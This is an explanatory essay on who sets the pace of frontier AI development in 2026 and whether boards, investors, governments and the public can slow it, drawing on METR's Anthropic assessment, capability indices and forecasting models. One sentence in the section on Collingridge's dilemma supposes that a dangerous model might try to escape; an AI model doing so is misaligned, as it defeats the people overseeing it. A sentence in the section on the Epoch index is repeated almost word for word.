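# Who sets the pace of frontier AI, and whether overseers can change it

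## What does it mean for AI research to outrun its overseers?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the industry calls frontier labs. The pace of frontier AI is how fast the best models become more capable, including models that a lab has built but not released. The labs' overseers are boards, investors, governments, legislatures and the public, who all claim some right to direct or check the labs. Whether these overseers could affect the pace at all became a political question in 2026.

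Within nine hours on 12 September, the leaders of the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development of their models, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Development continued anyway. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) then lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within a ten-day period in November.

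No binding rule limited any of this. In August, Siegler noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). ETV Bharat reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged the labs to police themselves on safety (*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered what he called an early outline of possible legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He asked for pacing, meaning deliberate control over when labs develop models above a given capability. He still thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

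### From training run to release

A frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that this stage is the longest and most expensive, and that it gives the model its basic abilities.

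In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as a proof or a programming job, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage has grown in importance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. It noted that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and with the labs' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

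The lab then uses the model itself, which is called internal deployment. Employees have it write code and help with experiments, and some of that work goes into building its successor. Release to customers is the last stage, and some models never reach it.

This sequence shows why a limit on release is not a limit on pace. If a government forbids a lab to sell a model, the lab can continue pretraining and reinforcement learning, and can use the forbidden model internally to build a better one. A sales ban would still hurt the lab indirectly, because revenue pays for chips. The difference between release and pace shows up in two estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR's corresponding figure was 1.9. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it had counted newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

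80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, points out that governments could also forbid labs to build stronger systems without affecting people's use of today's chatbots. Anthropic's own delay applied to development. UA.News reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next flagship from November to January while smaller-scale research continued. In his outline for legislation, Amodei likewise calls for risk assessments before each training run and before internal use, as well as before commercial release.

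### Who the overseers are

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that an overseer controls a lab only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt the action while halting it can still change the outcome. Those people must also be held accountable if they fail to do so. The power to warn or to publish a report does not count as control. None of the labs' overseers clearly meets this standard for the whole industry.

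A company's board comes closest to controlling the pace at a single lab, since it can dismiss the chief executive and order work to stop, but it has no power over rivals. Investors fund the labs and can refuse them more money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News, so it now has to answer to public shareholders. Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors could in principle put a price on risk but in practice more often reward speed.

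In the United States, the President and federal agencies have the expertise of the security services and can act quickly. Siegler describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, which again would act at the last stage of development. Congress could set one limit that binds every competing lab in the country. States can legislate too. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Foreign governments have authority only inside their own borders, but a lab that wants customers there has to obey local law. The public can vote, complain or cancel a subscription, but cannot act directly on a training run.

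Outside evaluators can only advise today, though they often look like overseers. 80,000 Hours recounts that the people who tested OpenAI's Astra model told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

These parties disagree with one another. In 2026, the chief executives of several labs want a common rule, while the administration with the most power over them has preferred self-policing, which doesn't fit the usual picture of reckless researchers and cautious officials. A claim that research has outrun "its overseers" therefore means little unless it specifies which overseer and what that overseer wanted.

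### Three ways of going beyond their wishes

Researchers can go ahead against an order. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui edited the genomes of human embryos and in 2018 announced the birth of twin girls, although Chinese rules barred the implantation of such embryos. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to prison the following year. The overseers had the power to punish him but did not learn of the work in time to stop it. Frontier AI has produced few disputes of this kind, largely because nobody has given labs an order about pace that they could disobey.

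Research can also go ahead when overseers have given no order, and Anthropic's acceleration is the clearest example. Its engineers broke no rule when they doubled their speed, because no rule limited it. Whether this was reckless or admirable, it was not defiance, and stricter enforcement would not change it.

Finally, research can move faster than the public wants when the public has no way to slow it. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, yet no ballot, regulator or market turns that opinion into a limit on any lab. Their poll answers are weaker than an order, since respondents have not weighed the tradeoffs or chosen a rule, but they do show that these people are not indifferent.

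The same event can fall under two of these headings. Anthropic's speed-up happened without an order from Congress and, if the polls are right, against the wishes of most Americans. A lab could also go against its shareholders or its government by slowing down when they wanted speed.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a standard account of why people lose control of work they delegate. A principal hires an agent who knows more about the work and has aims of his own, so the agent can pursue those aims without the principal noticing. Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied this idea to shareholders and managers in 1976. The usual remedies come from that setting and include inspection and pay tied to results the principal can observe.

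AI labs admit that they know more than their overseers about the pace of research. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the labs. Even specialists have misjudged the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

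Inspection narrowed the gap mostly for the inspectors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers, and McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as a second reason. Secrecy also suits a company about to sell shares, but the first reason may still be true. If it is, publishing the evidence would show the public more clearly how fast research is moving, but also speed it up. That is one argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a lab with access close to an employee's and can see what the public cannot. The public then has to trust them, and METR conceded that readers of its report must rely on its judgement more than they ideally would.

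Principal-agent theory fits less well in other respects. It assumes a principal who knows what he wants and an agent who wants something else. Here the principals disagree, and some of the agents say they too would like to go slower. The public also never hired the labs. If a lab keeps going only because it fears its rivals, inspecting it better will not slow it down.

### Collingridge's dilemma

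Even overseers who could see everything would have to decide when to act. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. A young technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms and customers have built so much around the technology that changing course is slow and expensive.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. Each such contract makes it more expensive to slow frontier AI development later, yet the harms that would justify a strict limit are still mostly forecasts.

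The main proposals for limiting speed take different sides of this dilemma. A checkpoint lets a lab continue until its model shows a dangerous ability, and then requires proof of safety. This allows more time to gather evidence, but as 80,000 Hours notes, the dangerous model exists by then, and thieves could steal it or it could try to escape. A ceiling on computing power acts earlier and on less evidence, so it may hold back harmless models. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they could easily correct once they learned more. That advice gets harder to follow as the pace rises, since there is less time between the first clear warning and the next generation of models.

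### Two measures of pace

Any argument about speed needs a speedometer. The two that people cite most are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

The index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

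where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, using the fact that many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, and so it can compare models that never sat the same exam. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale.

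The top score on this index rose from 122 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2), according to Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data, though a copy of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page gives the latest top score as 173. Epoch AI calculated a steady rise of 14 points a year from September 2024, using data up to the summer of 2026. If GPT-5 still scores 150, the top score has risen by about 19 points a year in the fifteen months since its release. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because it depends on a single new model and Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leaders extend about three points either way.

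That figure deserves little weight because it depends on one new model and because Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leaders extend about three points either way.

Other limits matter more. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, so old scores change: GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 in the trend table and 151 on its own page. Labs can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which inflates its score. Epoch also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check as it has in mathematics and programming. Nor does a high score mean that a model can do a job competently. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

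METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon fell to about 70 minutes, so the 12-hour figure does not mean that people could rely on the model to complete a long day's work unsupervised.

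In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so the index's rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days. The agreement is reassuring, although both measures draw on many of the same models.

The horizon is far less precise than a figure in hours suggests. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. The tasks also no longer measure the strongest systems well, and METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page covers only public models, sometimes long after release, because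 METR lacks the capacity to test everything.

Overseers who rely on published scores therefore learn how fast AI is advancing later than labs do, since labs can track it through internal tests and pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. METR's stay at Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to examine the internal figures, but even then the rate of progress was uncertain. The 1.9-fold acceleration had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Infobae reports, and METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast by comparison.

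## What determines how fast capabilities grow, and who controls it?

A lab's models improve faster when the lab has more compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), when it puts more of that compute into capability research, when its researchers find better ideas, and when AI does more of the research. Different people control these inputs, and no overseer controls them all.

### Who controls each input

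Chipmakers and power companies limit how quickly a lab's compute can grow, because the lab needs both chips and the electricity to run them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of how the company's Claude models help build their successors, lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as factors that could slow progress. Investors and customers supply the money. Governments can intervene by restricting what suppliers can sell. In November, Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its export restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of press reports.

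A lab's executives decide how many chips to order, though contracts as large as Anthropic's commit them years ahead. Ordering fewer would slow their own lab more than the industry, because while chips are scarce, the supplier can sell the chips they turn down to a rival.

Executives have more control over the compute they already have. They can move the same chips between serving customers, training stronger models and running safety research without any new factory. Outsiders rarely learn how a lab divides its compute among these uses. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. The company cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since safety research can take a lot of staff time and few chips.

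Researchers supply the ideas, but they need compute from their managers to test the ones that require large experiments, and executives decide what the lab publishes. Researchers also choose which research tasks to hand over to AI, while executives decide which internal models they may use and how many chips the AI agents get.

### An equation for the pace

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put these inputs into one equation. In words, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that

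pace = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^elasticity

and in symbols

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x(t) K(t))^ε

where

- F is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates machine-learning engineering. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The left side, dF/dt, is the amount F rises per month, which is the pace.
- K(t) is the lab's total compute in month t. Gan has it double every six months, so K(t) = K₀e^(gt), where K₀ is the compute at the start and g = ln 2/6.
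- x(t) is the share of that compute that goes to capability research.
- ε is the research elasticity, which measures how strongly the pace responds to extra research compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace.
- φ(F) is research productivity, the progress a lab gets from a given amount of research compute when its best model has capability F. AI's help with research enters here. Gan writes it as θe^(ρF), where θ is productivity at the start and ρ = ln 10, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the beginning.

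Human researchers have no symbol of their own. Their number and skill are in effect part of θ, which stays fixed.

The equation gives an arrival date, T, the month in which F reaches 1. Suppose the lab keeps its research share constant. Then (xK)^ε grows at the rate γ = εg = ln 2/12, which means that it doubles every twelve months. Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F) and adding up all the research from F = 0 to F = 1 gives

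∫₀¹ dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε × (e^(γT) − 1)/γ

The left side depends only on the technology, so it is the same number whatever share the lab chooses. Gan can therefore take a reference case, with research share x₀ and arrival date T₀, and set its right side equal to the right side for any other share x. K₀ and γ cancel, leaving

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

In the reference case, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research and arrives after 18 months. Capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γT₀) is 2^(18/12), or 2.828. If the lab cuts the research share to 25%, the ratio x₀/x is 2 and its square root is 1.414, so the right side becomes 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586. T is then 12 × log₂(3.586), or 22.1 months.

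Halving the research effort thus delays arrival by about four months. The delay is this short partly because progress scales with the square root of research effort, and partly because compute keeps growing, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. With a fixed stock of chips, the same halving would stretch 18 months to about 25.

By the same equation, if the lab stops capability research for the first year but keeps installing chips, it arrives after 23.2 months, so a twelve-month pause delays arrival by only about five months. If the lab keeps its 50% share but its compute stops growing on the first day, arrival takes nearly 32 months. Freezing compute is a much bigger intervention, since compute would otherwise have grown eightfold in 18 months, but the comparison does suggest that executives who promise to pause while their data centres expand are promising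 less than they appear to.

These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of any lab's capabilities. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the elasticity and the rate of compute growth. But the small effect of halving the share does not depend heavily on the elasticity. If the pace rose in full proportion to research compute (ε = 1) and the reference case still took 18 months, halving the share would delay arrival to 23.4 months.

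### Would less compute mean slower progress?

Two studies from 2025 approach this with data, and at first sight they disagree.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that METR's time horizon and the compute behind AI research both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments:

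dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Training and experiments both run on the lab's research compute, so when that compute grows more slowly, the lab trains smaller models and finds fewer algorithmic improvements than it otherwise would. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

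To turn this into dates, they reconstructed OpenAI's research spending from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and added OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030. On those forecasts, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. If users need it to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

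Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. If the theory is right, more compute should lengthen the horizon by a similar proportion in each family. This roughly held, with a single slope explaining about 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

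In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examines how much compute researchers needed to find algorithmic innovations. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total computation in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, though some of those needed many chips at once for a short test.

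Barnett then asked which innovations could still have been developed under strict limits on computation. About half could have been, whether the cap was the total computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett counts ideas, whereas Whitfill and colleagues forecast what finished models can do, which depends on both ideas and the compute to use them. A lab limited to GPT-2's compute budget might find half the ideas of the past decade and still be unable to train anything near the frontier. The two studies also differ on how researchers find ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits new ideas. Barnett counts only the experiments that made it into successful papers, so he leaves out failed experiments, which may have used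 far more compute, and any larger tests that came later. He also gives every innovation the same weight, regardless of its importance.

However, Barnett also found that among innovations that took more than negligible computation, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the typical such innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and he thinks caps at that level might slow algorithmic progress. But researchers under a cap would learn to use less computation, which his count doesn't reflect.

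I think the safest reading is that less compute would slow the models more than it would slow the ideas. The size of the effect is much less certain, and events since 2025 have weakened the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. Its dates already look too late. METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, and if it kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027. A more serious problem is that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In the forecast's simple model, progress speeds up only when compute growth does. Faster growth in experimental compute could still explain the acceleration within that model, but AI's help with research is the more obvious explanation, and Whitfill and colleagues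 deliberately left out the possibility of AI labour driving progress by itself.

### Does any one researcher or lab matter?

A researcher who worries about the pace of AI progress may decide that quitting is pointless, because somebody else would come up with their ideas a few months later. Executives make the same argument about their companies. The argument has historical support. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

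Some features of frontier AI make this more likely. Anthropic argues in its June account that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart and that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the pace depends mostly on tools and compute, and another competent person could use the same chips. Ideas also spread between developers. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself and taken twelve from elsewhere. That count probably understates how much it took from others, since developers tend to cite their own work.

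But the argument proves less than people who use it tend to think. Somebody might eventually find the same idea but find it later, and disputes about pace are about timing. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones on the Epoch index. That is more time than Gan's lab gains by halving its research.

Labs also act as though their ideas are hard to replace. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid giving rivals what McCandlish called a roadmap. Hiding it makes sense only if rivals would take longer without it.

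Individual researchers also differ in research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Members of the AI Futures Project assume in their model that a top researcher's taste is roughly four times as good as a median researcher's. Nobody has measured this gap well, but if the assumption is even half right, losing a few of the best people would hurt a lab. It would hurt more when chips are the bottleneck, because choosing the right experiments is then especially valuable and having more people to run them helps little.

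How much a single lab can slow the industry depends on how its rivals respond. Anthropic says that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is but achieve much less than a wider pause. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down part of the way, so a lab that stops changes the industry's pace by less than its own. The same is true of a single researcher who leaves, but not of a large group who leave together, because the remaining labs could not replace them all at once.

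### How much AI speeds up AI research

As AI does more of the work, researchers become easier to replace. In its June account, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it.

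Controlled tests are more informative. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program roughly three times faster, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task is close to ideal for AI because the goal is fixed and a computer can check the answer.

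Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the human choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

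By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj. "Led" means it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured.

None of these figures gives the speed-up of the lab as a whole. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The overall speed-up is then

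1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the lab would be only five times as fast, because people would spend as long as before on the other 20%. Anthropic already met this problem when Claude was writing most of the code and human review became a bottleneck.

The same formula could reconcile two estimates in METR's report. In informal polls in October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it sped up their own work by up to twelve times, according to Infobae, while METR estimated that the company as a whole had sped up only about twofold. A twelvefold gain on roughly half the work would produce an overall speed-up of 1.9. METR did not rely on the polls, which it called very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

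Lorica writes that METR, which interviewed roughly 15 employees, tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, this means AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. The central estimate also relies on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

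Some of the evidence on the other side also comes from inside labs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can complete only much shorter pieces of it. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. An earlier METR study of software developers found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

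Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail than OpenAI, so he and METR are mostly describing different companies. They also measure different things, since METR tracked progress on well-defined tasks and Naam looks at everyday work. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a lab alone, but it is weaker evidence that AI isn't already speeding up the people who run one. I find it hard to believe that AI's contribution at Anthropic is close to zero, but I would be no more surprised by a figure of 1.3 than by one of 2.

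METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit AI progress over the next twelve months. Infobae notes that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most widely cited, says that people influence the pace of AI progress, though forecasts can make it look outside their control. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple way to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading lab would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They subtract one from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate.

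Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The speed-up minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. If a rule or an agreement stretched the doubling time to ten months, the same calculation would put it in early 2030.

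The group admitted in that update that it had been unclear whether its dates allowed for such a slowdown. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some authors had explicitly assumed that they did not. The AI Futures Project therefore announced that all its forecasts would be conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible. Its model now also simulates the leading lab's training run, so the group can estimate how much a cut in compute would delay each milestone.

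Even with that condition, the forecast dates have moved a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later dates had seemed possible too. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to hold progress back, before counting any help from AI.

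METR's report changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote on 10 November that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They now also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

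Their methods give a range of dates. Extrapolating the trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and the trend in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods use data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. The full model had also failed an important test, since in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors, but thinks these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

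The new forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The authors hope this assumption turns out to be false, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If labs took that advice and the milestone came in 2031, the forecast would not have been wrong, because it applies only if there is no such slowdown.

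## Who inside an AI company can slow it down?

The people who could slow AI development soonest are the companies' employees, board members and shareholders. A few of them can order a training run to stop, while the rest can only make it more expensive or embarrassing to continue.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to check a company's claim that someone can say no. The company should name the person who decides, give the date the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. It should also point to a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that it has none. They regard a power to stop as an unproven claim if nobody has ever exercised it.

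### The chief executive

A chief executive can stop a training run. Amodei has held back several models. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that in the summer of 2022 he chose to do more safety testing rather than release the first Claude. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted about six months and had real commercial consequences.

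In February 2025, safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and rivals were about to launch their own models. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The software blog Tech Trenches describes a longer delay in 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote afterwards that the company had probably lost a large part of its lead of several months as a result.

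These decisions all delayed releases, so they didn't necessarily slow development. Later in 2026, both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, interrupted training itself.

Amodei has also promised more generally that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. The promise also includes no measurement that would oblige him to keep it.

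### The board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Under an unusual structure that Altman had helped design, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

Five days later, Altman was chief executive again. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

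The board had full legal authority and still lost, because a lab cannot train models without its researchers. Investors could not vote to overrule the directors, but one investor could hire the entire staff. The employees' equity also gave them a financial reason to side with the investors.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The directors never said they had dismissed Altman because research was moving too fast, and they gave staff little explanation of any kind. Employees who rebelled against an unexplained dismissal might still accept a pause with published reasons. No comparable revolt followed OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

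Helen Toner, who served on that board, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that neither industry nor government should have full control. She called for a government agency with enough technical skill to engage with companies on what they are building. She also suggests relying less on public release as the main safety checkpoint.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. There is no public record of the committee stopping a training run.

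### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Both companies have another body above or beside the board that is supposed to protect the public interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that it cannot, since the Trust can act only through the directors it chooses. An Anthropic spokesperson also said in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

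To stop a training run against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would therefore have to learn of the danger, find directors willing to act, and have those directors instruct or replace him. The staff would then have to accept the result, which OpenAI's staff did not. The trustees would also face the seven co-founders, including Amodei. A single share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

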